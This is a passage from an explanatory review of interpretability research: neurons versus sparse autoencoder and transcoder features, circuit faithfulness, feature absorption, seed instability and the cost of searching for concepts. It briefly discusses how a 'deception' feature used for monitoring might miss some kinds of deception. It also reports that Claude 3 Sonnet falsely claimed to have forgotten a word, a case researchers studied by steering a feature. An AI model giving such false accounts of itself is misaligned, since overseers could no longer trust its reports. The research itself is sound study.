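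The lens can identify only concepts that are single tokens, and its output is noisy in roughly the first third of the model. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* relates the lens mathematically to the best possible linear readout and works out where the model's nonlinearity makes the two differ. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, traced some of the noise to token positions with erratic gradients. Their J++ lens fits a separate Jacobian to each cluster of activations and gives little weight to the clusters that produce poor readings.

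The J-lens can change how a neuron is interpreted. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which is active both for the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for John, the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases the neuron contributes the word "John", although its activating text makes it look like a typical polysemantic neuron. Its activation is negative, so it contributes the word by subtracting its output vector, as in the second row of the table above. An automated description based on activating text did not mention "John". *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) treats each neuron as a steering vector that the context switches on, and also tries using neurons as detectors.

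### Why researchers gave up on neurons in 2023

In 2023, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had language models describe neurons and found about 1.7% of them interpretable by their most generous measure. That year, Anthropic's "Towards Monosemanticity" scored the neurons of its small one-layer model out of 14. The median neuron got 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. Nick Cammarata, who started the OpenAI project and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, recalls both figures in his essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026).

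Anthropic concluded in *Decomposing language models into understandable components* that uninterpretable neurons had been "a serious roadblock" and that groups of neurons might offer a way around it. Shone and Dunlap list other reasons why researchers moved on from single neurons: descriptions of a neuron changed with the text they came from, representations seemed to change from layer to layer, and facts seemed to be spread over many neurons. Most tools since then have relied on learned features, on directions in the residual stream, or on separate models that describe activations in words.

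These results were real, but they show only that the methods of 2023 could not describe the neurons, not that the neurons were meaningless. The methods scored neurons by the text that activated them, and a neuron like the one for "John" would score badly even though its effect is easy to name.

### Small circuits made of neurons

One argument for learned features was that they explain a behaviour with fewer parts than neurons do. In January 2026, Arora and colleagues showed that this advantage came largely from how earlier studies had measured neurons.

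They looked for circuits, which are small sets of units that are sufficient for a behaviour. Their main test was subject-verb agreement. After "The parents", for example, Llama 3.1 8B should prefer "are" to "is". They used 300 pairs of sentences to find each circuit and 40 others to test it. To test a circuit, they replaced the activation of every unit outside it with that unit's average and measured m, the model's preference for the correct verb:

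faithfulness = (m with only the circuit − m with nothing) / (m with the full model − m with nothing)

Suppose the preference is 5 in the full model, 1 when every unit is set to its average, and 4.8 when only the units outside the circuit are set to their averages. The circuit's faithfulness is then (4.8 − 1) / (5 − 1), or 0.95. A second test did the reverse and set only the circuit's units to their averages. If the preference falls to 1.2, the same formula gives 0.05. This second score, called completeness, should be near zero, because a high score means that other parts of the model can do the same job.

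Earlier studies had used the output of the whole MLP layer as their "neuron" baseline, but that output is in the coordinates of the residual stream, which have no special meaning. When Arora and colleagues used the activations of the neurons themselves, the circuits became about 100 times smaller, which closed much of the gap with SAE features. They closed the rest with RelP, a better way to estimate how much each unit matters. The usual method averages gradients over several steps between two inputs, which is slow and noisy in deep models. RelP replaces the nonlinear operations with linear approximations and needs only one pass. With about 200 neurons, both scores were almost perfect.

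Subject-verb agreement is a simple grammatical task, and the neurons in a small circuit are not necessarily readable. But Arora and colleagues also studied questions that require the model to get from a city to its state and then to the state's capital. Small groups of neurons corresponded to steps such as getting from city to state, and steering those neurons changed the answer.

Shabalin and Piotrowski asked in October what a transcoder adds to the neurons it imitates. A transcoder feature has an encoder direction, which determines what activates it, and a decoder direction, which it adds to the layer's output. They compared the features of 13 open transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with the neurons of the same layers. They called a feature a "neuron feature" if both its directions matched those of a single neuron with a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7.

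In the late layers of the Gemma models, much of what the transcoders found was already there as neurons. Neuron features made up 5.9% of the dictionary in the smallest model (1 billion parameters) and 37.1% in the largest (27 billion). They accounted for 57.9% and 82.8% of all feature activations, because they were active much more often than other features.

The remaining features were less reliable. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders on one layer of Gemma 3 4B, varying only the random starting weights, and counted the features that appeared in both. With 32,000 features per transcoder, about 9,800 recurred, and 78% of those were neuron features. With a million, only 22,000 recurred, close to the layer's neuron count of 20,480, which counts each sign of a neuron separately. But slightly more than half of those 22,000 were not neuron features, so large transcoders do find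 some stable structure that no single neuron matches.

Shabalin and Piotrowski also compared how the layer and the transcoder respond to small changes in the input. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the full transcoder scored about 0.3. The neuron features alone scored the same, and all the other features together scored about 0.05. When they kept only the strongest neurons and added a simple linear correction, the model's predictions stayed closer to the original than with a transcoder, even though the transcoder reconstructed the layer's output better. Some of what the transcoder reconstructs therefore seems to have little effect on the model's predictions.

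Their experiments also support transcoders in several cases:

- **Specific phrases.** Out of 1,500 two-word phrases, the selected transcoder feature was most active on the right phrase 75.6% of the time, while the selected neuron almost never was.
- **Weaker activations.** Neurons were about as easy to interpret as transcoder features at their highest activations but clearly harder over their full range.
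- **Early layers.** Neuron features were rare in roughly the first half of the model.
- **The colour red.** When Gemma 3 4B translated the Russian word for "red", three polysemantic neurons were active in one layer. Some transcoder features combined two to four neurons and responded only to red.

The example of red suggests that some concepts need a combination of neurons, as the superposition hypothesis predicts. The study also did not examine SAEs trained on the residual stream, such as the one that found the Golden Gate Bridge feature. The residual stream carries the combined output of many layers, so a feature found there may not have a matching neuron in any single layer.

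### Cats, cars and dogs

The case for superposition began with image models, and Cammarata helped to make it. The most famous polysemantic neuron, in an early image-recognition network called InceptionV1, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it responded to a V shape they share, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review.

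*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) described another standard example, a circuit in which a car detector seemed to pass its signal to a group of dog neurons. The two researchers who found it thought the network was storing "car" as a combination of dog neurons, from which later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron uses that combination, and knows of no other published circuit of the same kind.

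Reinterpreting two old examples doesn't show how common polysemantic neurons are. Cammarata's better evidence comes from retraining InceptionV1 at the same size and on the same data, but with architectural changes that engineers had since developed to help deep layers learn. Almost none of the neurons in the original network's last layer were easy to interpret, compared with 99 to 100% in the retrained version.

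Cammarata then trained versions that differed in size by a factor of up to 300. Neurons in the smaller versions stood for broader categories. A small network had one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger one had separate neurons for particular kinds. If networks mix unrelated concepts because they run out of neurons, the small versions should have contained more of these mixtures, but they did not.

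This is good evidence that a shortage of neurons did not cause the confusion in InceptionV1's last layer. It is weaker evidence about language models, which have to represent far more than the contents of a photograph. It also complicates the choice between searching a finished model and building concepts in, because the architectural changes made a later search much easier, although nobody introduced them to make the network readable. A developer could choose them to make a model easier to search, without specifying any concepts in advance.

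### How many jobs a neuron has

Cammarata reports a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B that counts the positive and negative sides of each neuron separately. Roughly 90% of these halves had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2 to 4% were not yet understood. Results were similar in other models, including some with trillions of parameters.

Cammarata acknowledges that the percentages depend on the threshold for weak activations and on how broadly one defines a job. His essay describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually also the phrase "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". He calls this pattern recursive generalization, in which a neuron branches out from something it already detects to something closely related. Similarly, a neuron for the *Titanic* responds weakly to stories about other voyages and to steam engines.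 Cammarata counts such branches as part of one job, but a stricter definition could separate them into several. The increase from 1.7% in 2023 to 90% in 2026 does not measure progress on a single scale, because the models, the tools and the standard all changed.

Goodfire's follow-up study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), relies less on judgment. For each neuron studied in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the team traced which earlier neurons activate it and which later ones use its output, then grouped these patterns into "modes". Most neurons had either a single mode or one whose effect far outweighed the others. One neuron, for example, stands for Colorado but has a rare second mode for tornadoes. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, a more cautious position than the title of Cammarata's essay suggests.

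Shone and Dunlap looked at the neuron's output instead. They measured how often a neuron adds two unrelated concepts to the residual stream at once, and found this in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers, and the meaning stayed roughly the same across most of the model, which addresses the old worry that each layer uses its own code.

The 1% figure is based on what neurons contribute, so some of the other 99% may still respond to more than one thing. The "John" neuron has two unrelated triggers, a hacking tool and an evangelist, but passes this test because it contributes the same word each time. It is debatable whether that amounts to one meaning, since the triggers share only a name. The figure may also be too low, because the J-lens describes every vector in terms of single tokens and could miss a second concept that no single token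 names.

Together, these studies support the claim that a strongly active neuron in a language model usually has one of a few effects that a person can name. This claim is weaker than "one neuron, one concept", but the studies still make it hard to argue that neurons mostly combine concepts at random.

### How well the descriptions predict

Tigges and colleagues had AI agents study each neuron and write a description of it, then tested the descriptions in three ways. In one test, a second model had to tell text that activates the neuron from random text using only the description, and it was right 95% of the time. This test is fairly easy, because a vague description may be enough. For example, if a neuron activates on passages about Colorado, someone who knew only that it responds to "American places" could probably tell those passages from random text.

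In the harder simulation test, the researchers switched a neuron off, which made the model's predictions worse. They then replaced its activations with values that the second model had predicted, token by token, from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that the best possible replacement would have repaired. The description therefore captured most of what mattered about the neuron, but only for strong activations.

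In the third test, a model used the description to write new text meant to activate the neuron. Some of this text activated it more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. A description that only summarised the known passages would be unlikely to achieve this, so the result suggests that the agents had identified what the neuron responds to. The neuron may still have other triggers that the agents never tried.

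Testing predictions on new text is the right way to address the dead-salmon problem, and it is much more demanding than asking whether a label sounds plausible. The main gap in these tests is weak activations. Cammarata says weak activations usually add related topics rather than unrelated ones, but Shabalin and Piotrowski found that neurons become harder to interpret as their activations get weaker. The Golden Gate Bridge feature had the same problem.

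### How much of the model the neurons explain

Weak activations would matter less if the model hardly used them. Tigges and colleagues tested this by setting the weakest 92.2% of activations to zero on every token. The model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, rose by only 2.9%.

In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, each MLP layer consists of many small blocks called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. The chosen experts contain 4,096 neurons per layer, and the researchers kept the strongest 320. About as many units were active in the Golden Gate Bridge dictionary for an average token, though that dictionary covered only one point in its model.

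The count left out the shared expert, which every token also passes through and which the researchers left unchanged. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), inneratom-ai, a group that posts on the forum LessWrong, calculated that with the shared expert included, the same rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons rather than 7.8%. The group reduced this to 12%, for the same rise in loss, by ranking all the neurons together.

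The group then applied the 2.9% limit to 23 open models and counted how many neurons each one needed per token, over all its layers. Its results for ordinary models, which have no separate experts, were:

| Model family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
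| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed per token still rose about 20-fold. The number matters more than the share to someone who wants to follow a model's computation. Even with a perfect description of every neuron, they would have to follow hundreds of thousands of active neurons for a single token in the largest Gemma 3 model. Arora and colleagues needed only about 200 neurons because they explained one choice between two verb forms, while this test covers everything the model predicts.

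In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai also found that neurons look selective partly because the router has already sorted the tokens. An expert that receives mostly one kind of token will contain neurons that seem selective for it. The group has not yet checked this in the model Goodfire used, where routing depends less on which token is being processed.

A small average loss can also hide rare failures. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that researchers took up this work largely to foresee unexpected and harmful behaviour, and questions whether results on ordinary text serve that purpose. The objection is fair, because if a neuron matters only in situations missing from the test text, deleting its activations won't affect the test result.

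Several well-known researchers rejected the broader conclusions that readers drew from Cammarata's essay. *Media Monitor* relays their views from MIT Technology Review. Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch that makes the underlying problems no easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that people understand less than 0.01% of the best models' computation, and objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind called the work interesting but said it does not significantly change the overall state of the field. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026) also lists Nanda among those who dispute the claim.

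Potts made the "hunch" objection in October, before Goodfire published its measurements, and it is somewhat weaker now. Hilton's objection is as strong as before. People could quite possibly describe 90% of the neurons in a model and still understand almost none of its computation, because the share of neurons described doesn't measure the share of computation understood. Cammarata accepts part of this, saying that some readers have taken the claims too far and that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.

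Shone and Dunlap's findings about facts show why combinations are important. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. Most of those neurons stood for concepts related to the fact, so a person could read them one at a time. But to explain the answer, the person would also need to know how the neurons work together and how the attention layers, which contain no neurons of this kind, bring the relevant information to the right position in the text.

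## Why the search for a given concept is hard

Suppose a researcher wants the feature for a particular concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge or lying to a user. A dictionary gives each feature a number and a direction, but no name. In the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary, about 12 million features were active at least once, and reading them all at one minute each would take one person about 100 years of full-time work. The researcher needs a way to narrow the list, but even a good method fails if the dictionary has no feature for the concept or spreads it over many features.

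### Ways to search a dictionary

Templeton and colleagues mostly searched by giving Sonnet a short prompt about the concept and looking at the features that were most active on a chosen word. For "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", the top five features were for the bridge itself, the word "bridge" in several languages, phrases containing "Golden Gate", the word "Bridge" in the names of particular bridges, and landmarks such as Machu Picchu. A researcher looking for the bridge could plausibly pick any of the five, so they still have to read the text that activates each one.

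A single prompt also activates features for punctuation, grammar and individual words, so the team used contrasting prompts. They kept the features that were active on every prompt about the concept and removed those that were also active on a similar prompt about something else. To study how Sonnet represents itself, they asked it questions such as "What is it like to be you?" and removed the features that also responded to a question about the weather. The remaining features included ones for ghosts and souls, for robots, and for people who insincerely answer that they are fine. The result depends on the choice of contrast, because the method also keeps features that respond to any other difference between the two sets of prompts. For insecure code, the team had a small labelled dataset, so they trained a linear classifier on the feature activations to find features that separated safe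 code from unsafe code.

Researchers can also look at a relevant feature's neighbours, the features whose directions are closest to it. This turns up related concepts that nobody thought to write a prompt for, but researchers must first find one relevant feature by other means.

Attribution works backwards from the model's output. The researcher picks two possible next words and calculates g, the gradient of the difference between their scores with respect to the activation vector. The estimated effect of feature i is then

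effect ≈ f_i(x) × (g · d_i)

where f_i(x) is the feature's activation and d_i its direction. If the activation is 2.3 and g · d_i is 0.5, turning the feature off should reduce the model's preference by about 1.15. One gradient gives an estimate for every feature, whereas turning features off one at a time requires a separate run for each.

Templeton and colleagues tried this on the sentence "John says, 'I want to be alone right now.' John feels", comparing "sad" with "happy" as the next word. The features with the highest attribution were one for wanting to be alone and one for sadness. Ranking by activation also put the feature for wanting to be alone near the top, but the next features were for the word "be" in phrases like "want to be" and for the word "alone". On the question about Kobe Bryant and the state capital, eight of the ten features with the highest attribution were among the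 ten with the largest measured effect, compared with three of the ten most active. However, attribution finds a concept only if the concept affects the chosen output. On some other prompts, it returned mostly features for the words of the question or the answer.

Researchers can also have a language model describe every feature and then search the descriptions as text. In *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models*, Marcílio-Jr and Eler (2026) had GPT-5 mini describe 36,864 features of the small model SmolLM2, using the 16 passages that most activated each feature. Searching such descriptions is fast, but the results can be hard to use. At least six of the features they list have nearly the same description, roughly "decorative symbols that mark menus, lists or headings". Another feature's description mentions file extensions, abbreviations and the words "eyes", "dry" and "nasal", and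 it is hard to imagine a query someone would write to find it.

### Rare concepts have no feature of their own

Templeton and colleagues measured how complete their dictionaries were by giving Sonnet the name of a concept, taking the five most active features on the last token, and having Sonnet describe them. A person then judged whether any description singled out the concept. Sonnet can list all the London boroughs and name dozens of streets in many of them, but even the largest dictionary had features for only about 60% of the boroughs.

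The team then compared 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. Whether a concept had a feature depended closely on how often its name appeared in text. For each dictionary, the odds passed 50% at a frequency slightly below one divided by the number of live features, meaning those that were ever active:

| Dictionary | Live features, roughly | A feature becomes more likely than not at about |
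|---|---|---|
| 1M | 1 million | 1 mention per million tokens |
| 4M | 2.7 million | 1 mention per 2.7 million tokens |
| 34M | 12 million | 1 mention per 12 million tokens |

A village that appears once in 100 million tokens is about eight times too rare for the largest dictionary, so it probably has no feature there. A dictionary would need around 100 million live features to have a 50% chance of including one for the village, and about a billion for a concept that appears once in a billion tokens.

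Training compute rises faster than the dictionary grows. The compute needed to train an SAE is proportional to the number of features multiplied by the amount of training data. If each concept must appear a fixed number of times in the data for the SAE to learn it, the data must grow in proportion to the number of features, so compute grows with the square of that number. Going from 12 million live features to a billion, an increase of about 83 times, would then take about 7,000 times as much compute. This assumes that the share of dead features stays at 65%, but that share rose with each larger dictionary, so the true factor could be higher unless training improves.

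It is unclear whether a concept is harder to find because it is rare in the SAE's training text or because it is rare in Sonnet's. The two sets of text were similar, so a concept that was rare in one was rare in the other. If the cause is rarity in the SAE's text, a researcher could train the SAE on extra passages about the concept. That would help less if Sonnet had barely learned to distinguish the concept from others.

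A dictionary of the right size can still miss rare concepts. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tested SAEs on artificial activations generated from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. Each SAE was trained with exactly 3,200 features and the correct sparsity. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real models, four kinds of SAE each explained 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the true features and the other three recovered between 7% and 9%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most frequent.

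Explained variance is therefore a poor guide to whether a particular concept is in the dictionary. Rare features contribute little to the average error, so an SAE can miss most of them and still score well. The artificial features occurred independently of each other, unlike real concepts, but the researchers expect realistic correlations to make recovery harder.

### One concept in several features

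Frequent concepts have the opposite problem. As dictionaries grow, one feature tends to split into several narrower ones, as the "San Francisco" feature split into eleven. Splitting is often harmless. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found that an SAE for the open model Gemma 2 2B had one feature for words starting with a lowercase "l" and another for words starting with a capital "L". Anyone who knows about both features can combine them.

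They detected such splits by training a probe on the single best feature, then on the best two, and so on. A feature that clearly improves the probe probably belongs to the same concept. For "L", the second feature improved the probe a lot, while for "N" extra features made little difference. But this method requires labelled examples, and a researcher who has only a name and a few prompts may stop at the first feature. Templeton and colleagues similarly suspect that Sonnet has many features for different kinds of code error besides the one they found, even though that one responds to misspelled variables, division by zero and much else.

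Chanin and colleagues also identified a less visible failure, which they call feature absorption. It happens when one concept implies another. The word "short" always starts with S, so a model that represents both facts has both directions in its activation whenever "short" appears. Call the directions s and t, for "starts with S" and "short", and suppose they have length 1 and are at right angles. The activation is s + t. The SAE can write it in two ways:

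| Features used | Strengths | Sparsity penalty (λ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| "starts with S" and "short" | 1 and 1 | 2 |
| One feature pointing along s + t | 1.41 | 1.41 |

Both versions are perfectly accurate, but training favors the one that uses a single feature. The SAE therefore learns to put the "starts with S" direction into the "short" feature and to keep the general feature off for that word. The general feature still works for other words, so the gap is easy to overlook.

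Chanin and colleagues produced this effect in a toy model with four features. The SAE recovered all four perfectly when they occurred independently. The researchers then made one feature, present in 5% of inputs, appear only with another, present in 25%. The SAE's unit for the more common feature stopped responding whenever the rarer one was present, so it missed a fifth of its cases. Chanin and colleagues also proved that absorption lowers the SAE's loss in such a hierarchy.

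The same thing happens in Gemma. Feature 6510 in one SAE looks like a detector for words that start with S, but it does not activate on "short". Feature 1085 activates on "short" in its various spellings. Its direction is only about a fifth as similar to a probe's "starts with S" direction as feature 6510's is, but on "short" it is about five times as active as feature 6510 normally is. It therefore contributes about as much of the "starts with S" direction as feature 6510 normally does.

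To check that the model uses this contribution, the researchers asked Gemma for the first letter of "short" and turned features off one at a time. Turning off feature 1085 had by far the largest effect on the answer. After they removed the "starts with S" part from its direction, turning the feature off no longer made a significant difference.

A word counts as a case of absorption if a probe classifies it correctly, all the main features for the letter are inactive on it, and a single other feature, pointing partly in the probe's direction, affects the spelling much more than any other feature does. The absorption rate is the number of such words divided by the number the probe classifies correctly. Every SAE tested, including hundreds of published ones, showed absorption, and larger and sparser dictionaries showed more of it. The measure probably misses cases, because it ignores words on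 which the main feature is weakly active or several features share the absorption.

Absorption does not affect every pair of related concepts. In Sonnet, the general feature for the word "bridge" was active alongside the one for the Golden Gate Bridge. But a researcher can't tell from the examples that activate a feature most strongly where it wrongly fails to activate. This matters most for monitoring, where a "deception" feature that is accurate whenever it is active could still fail to activate for particular kinds of deception.

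### The same model, different dictionaries

If larger dictionaries split concepts more finely, there might be a size at which each feature is a basic unit. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, 2025) tests this idea in two ways, one of which is to move features from a large SAE into a small one. Some of these features improve the reconstruction, which means that the small dictionary lacked something. Others only replace features it already had.

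Small dictionaries are therefore incomplete, but the features in large ones are not basic units either. The other test trains an SAE on the directions in an existing dictionary, rather than on the model's activations. Many of these directions are combinations of more general ones. Chanin and colleagues mention an Einstein feature that breaks down into parts such as "German", "physicist" and "starts with E". There may be no correct dictionary size for deciding whether "Einstein" is one feature or several. Leask recommends either looking for a different method or choosing the size that suits the task.

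Researchers choose an SAE's size, but the features it learns also depend on the random numbers from which its training starts. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in those numbers, using the same activations in the same order. They matched the features of the two dictionaries as closely as possible and called a feature shared if its encoder and decoder directions both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of its partner. In the small model Pythia 160M, with 32,768 features per dictionary, 42% were shared. In Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features per dictionary, 30% were shared.

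In each of nine SAEs trained on Pythia from different random starts, about 35% of the features appeared in none of the others. Features that appeared in only one SAE were harder to interpret on average, but some had clear meanings, such as one that responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A researcher looking for that concept would find it or miss it depending on the random start.

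How serious this is depends on which features change. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and estimated how often each feature reappeared. The average was about 75%, but most features reappeared either almost always or almost never. This average is not directly comparable with the 42% and 30% above, because the models and dictionary sizes differ, and Paulo and Belrose found that smaller dictionaries share more of their features.

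The stable features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs. Removing them damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable features, which were active less than half as often. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the descriptions of unstable features and 11% of those of stable ones. The features that change between runs therefore seem to be mostly about fragments of words, punctuation and other surface details, so a search for a common, meaningful concept should be fairly repeatable.

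Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable features together cover much the same region of activation space in every run. Suppose one dictionary describes a four-dimensional region with four perpendicular directions, and another uses four different perpendicular directions, each combining the first four in equal magnitude. Every direction in the second set then has a cosine similarity of only 0.5 or −0.5 with every direction in the first, so none counts as a match, although both sets span the same region. If a concept lies in such a region, there may be no single right feature to look for, and it may be better to study the group.

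### Finding a match by coincidence

A search usually returns something, because some feature is always the best match. When a model has millions of features, unrelated ones can match by chance. Suppose a researcher keeps any feature that is active on five prompts about a concept and silent on five others, and that an unrelated feature is active on any given prompt 5% of the time. The chance that it passes is about one in four million, but if all 12 million live features behaved like this, about three would pass.

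*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* makes the same point with real activations and partly random SAEs. The researchers searched each SAE's dictionary for the single feature that best predicted a concept, such as the sentiment of a review, the language of a text or a person's profession. These features had an accuracy of 0.72 in fully trained SAEs and 0.69 in the partly random ones, compared with 0.50 for guessing. The researchers' explanation is that among tens of thousands of features, some will correlate with almost any concept.

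The strength of this evidence depends on how random the random SAEs were. Those with results closest to normal SAEs had feature directions that could move during training, as long as they kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values. Such a direction can still reach a similarity of 0.6 with a concept at right angles to its starting point, so it can learn a good deal. Results were worse when the directions could not move at all. For one type of SAE, the fully trained version explained 85% of the variance, the loosely constrained version 79% and the version with fixed directions 58%. On the editing test, SAEs with fixed directions scored 0.57 to 0.62 and normal SAEs 0.72 to 0.74.

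Training therefore improves the features, but a good search score does not show that a feature is one of the model's own units. A researcher can reduce the risk of a coincidental match by testing a candidate on many new examples and running the same search on a partly random dictionary for comparison.

### What the reconstruction leaves out

A search through features can't find anything that is only in the unexplained remainder. In the travel-guide example, the model could still use the faint "engineering" reading that the SAE set to zero, but a search through the features would miss it.

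Researchers can measure how much a model relies on what the SAE misses by running the model on the SAE's reconstruction alone. In the GPT-4 test that Sharkey and colleagues cite, predictions became much worse even with 16 million features, so a small dictionary does not fully explain the decline.

A larger dictionary would recover part of the remainder, since some of it comes from rare concepts. But the remainder may not all be missing features. Chanin and colleagues cite work in which Joshua Engels and others found that some of the error could not be broken down linearly. If so, adding more directions of the same kind will not capture that part.

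### What a search costs

Training SAEs on small models is cheap. Each SAE in the random-baseline study took about 12 hours to train on one A100 graphics processor, using 500 million tokens. At that rate, training one SAE for each of Gemma 2 2B's 26 layers would take about 312 processor-hours. This would cost about $620, assuming $2 an hour, and training nine versions of each SAE to check their stability would raise the total to about $5,600.

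Describing the features adds to the bill. Suppose a language model reads 16 passages of 50 tokens per feature, plus 100 tokens of instructions, and writes a description of 50 tokens. Suppose also that it costs $0.25 per million tokens read and $2 per million written. For the 12 million live features in the largest Sonnet dictionary:

| Step | Tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the passages | 10.8 billion | $2,700 |
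| Writing the descriptions | 0.6 billion | $1,200 |
| Reading 100 more passages per feature to test its description | 60 billion | $15,000 |

That comes to $18,900 for one layer, or about $945,000 for a 50-layer model with a dictionary of this size at each layer. A large AI company could afford this. The larger obstacle is the cost of training dictionaries big enough to include rare concepts.

Training a dictionary is more worthwhile the more searches it serves. Templeton and colleagues point out that it has to be trained only once, after which a search often takes only one or a few prompts. A probe needs labelled examples for each concept, and the person who trains it has to think of the concept first. For example, when Sonnet falsely responded that it had forgotten a word, the team noticed that a feature for inner conflict was active. Increasing that feature's activation made Sonnet give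 the word. The team say they might not have predicted that this feature would matter.

### Adebayo's objection

Julius Adebayo, who runs Guide Labs, thinks these failures have a common cause that better search tools will not remove. In the March 2026 revision of *Interpretable Intelligence* (2024), Adebayo argues that ordinary training lets a model represent one concept in several ways, and that inspecting the model afterwards cannot show which of them matters. Adebayo compares this kind of inspection to reading tea leaves.

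A language model trained on taxi rides in Manhattan gave almost perfect directions, but when researchers reconstructed the street map implied by its answers, they found streets with impossible orientations and flyovers that do not exist. Good performance therefore doesn't guarantee a coherent internal representation.

If Adebayo is right, someone who wants to remove or control a concept would have to find every place where the model encodes it, because the model could go on using any they missed. They would also have to repeat the search for each new model. Madsen and colleagues, a group that includes Adebayo, therefore propose fixing the list of concepts before training, so that every model trained this way has the same list.

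Some evidence supports this. The feature for "short" partly represents "starts with S", and code errors probably have many features. Templeton and colleagues also believe that large models spread many features across several layers. The residual stream at the middle of the model does not yet contain what later layers add.

Other parts of the argument are weaker. Adebayo cites the disagreement between SAEs trained with different random seeds, but those SAEs were all trained on the same model, so the disagreement shows that the search has several solutions, not that the model is disorganized. Researchers can also sometimes tell which representation matters. Chanin and colleagues identified the one that Gemma used to spell "short" by turning features off. This required a probe, a well-defined task and a separate test for each word, which is feasible for first letters but much harder for a concept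 like deception. The studies of neurons also suggest that ordinary training can produce fairly clean units without being designed to do so. Adebayo also has a commercial interest in the alternative, although that doesn't affect whether the argument is correct.

### Why a failed search proves little

If a search finds no feature for a concept, the model may still represent it. In the clearest example, Sonnet could name all the London boroughs, but the search did not find a feature for every one. The dictionary may also represent a concept through a combination of features. Templeton and colleagues suggest that a feature for large cities that are not capitals and another for places in New York State would together identify New York City.

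The concept may also be in a different part of the model from the one the researcher is searching. When Gemma names the first letter of a word, attention moves that information from the word itself to the end of the prompt by about layer 17 of 26. After that layer, changing features on the original word has little effect, so a researcher who tested only those features could wrongly conclude that the model did not use the information.

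Sometimes researchers look for the wrong concept. An early study of Othello-GPT, a small model trained on transcripts of the board game Othello, assumed the model tracked which squares held black pieces and which held white. The model turned out to track which pieces belonged to the player whose turn it was. Someone searching for a "black piece" feature could have failed even though the model had a clear representation of the board. Templeton and colleagues cite this case as an argument for dictionaries, which don't require guessing the right categories beforehand.

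A failed search is stronger evidence that a model lacks a concept if the same method reliably finds other concepts that are about as frequent. Before concluding that the concept is absent, a researcher should also check whether the model can answer questions about it and whether a probe can detect it. This matters for safety, because failing to find a feature for deceiving users could mean that the model has no such representation, that the dictionary was too small or that the prompts were wrong.

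### Better dictionaries, maps and agents

Changing the SAE helps with some of these failures but can make others worse. TopK SAEs recovered by far the most features in the artificial data, and recovered 99.9% when all features were equally frequent. But in Paulo and Belrose's tests, TopK dictionaries differed more between random seeds than those of older SAEs with a sparsity penalty. Matryoshka SAEs, which arrange features in nested groups from general to specific, found slightly more concepts of medium frequency in the artificial data but missed some of the most frequent ones. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every type of SAE they tried, and concluded that adjusting the size or sparsity was not enough to prevent it.

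Seed dependence looks easier to reduce. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features of several SAEs, removed near-duplicates and built a new dictionary from those that reappeared most often. After brief further training, it explained nearly as much variance as a normal SAE and had far fewer unstable features. The method multiplies the training compute by the number of SAEs in the pool, but it needed only a modest number. It also favours features that every run finds, so it is unlikely to help with a rare concept that only one run found.

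Marcílio-Jr and Eler built Concept Explorer, a tool for browsing the features a dictionary contains. It places features with similar descriptions near each other on a map, starting with a few broad groups that the user can open to see finer ones. Isolated points are often rare features. They found one that specializes in dashes and list markers in a large cluster about punctuation. Browsing addresses a weakness of text search, which requires the user to know what to ask for. So far the evidence is their own exploration of one small model, and the quality of the descriptions limits how useful the map can be.

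AI agents could take over much of the remaining labour. Templeton and colleagues already used Claude to write varied prompts for their searches, and Goodfire's agents have studied and described individual neurons, which can be studied without a dictionary. An agent could write contrasting prompts, read the candidate features, turn them off, look for exceptions such as "short", and repeat this for thousands of concepts. It would test many more candidates than a person could, so it would need stricter checks against coincidence. If the dictionary has no feature for a concept, the agent would have to train a new dictionary or look for the concept by other means.

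## Whether found features beat simpler tools for detection and steering

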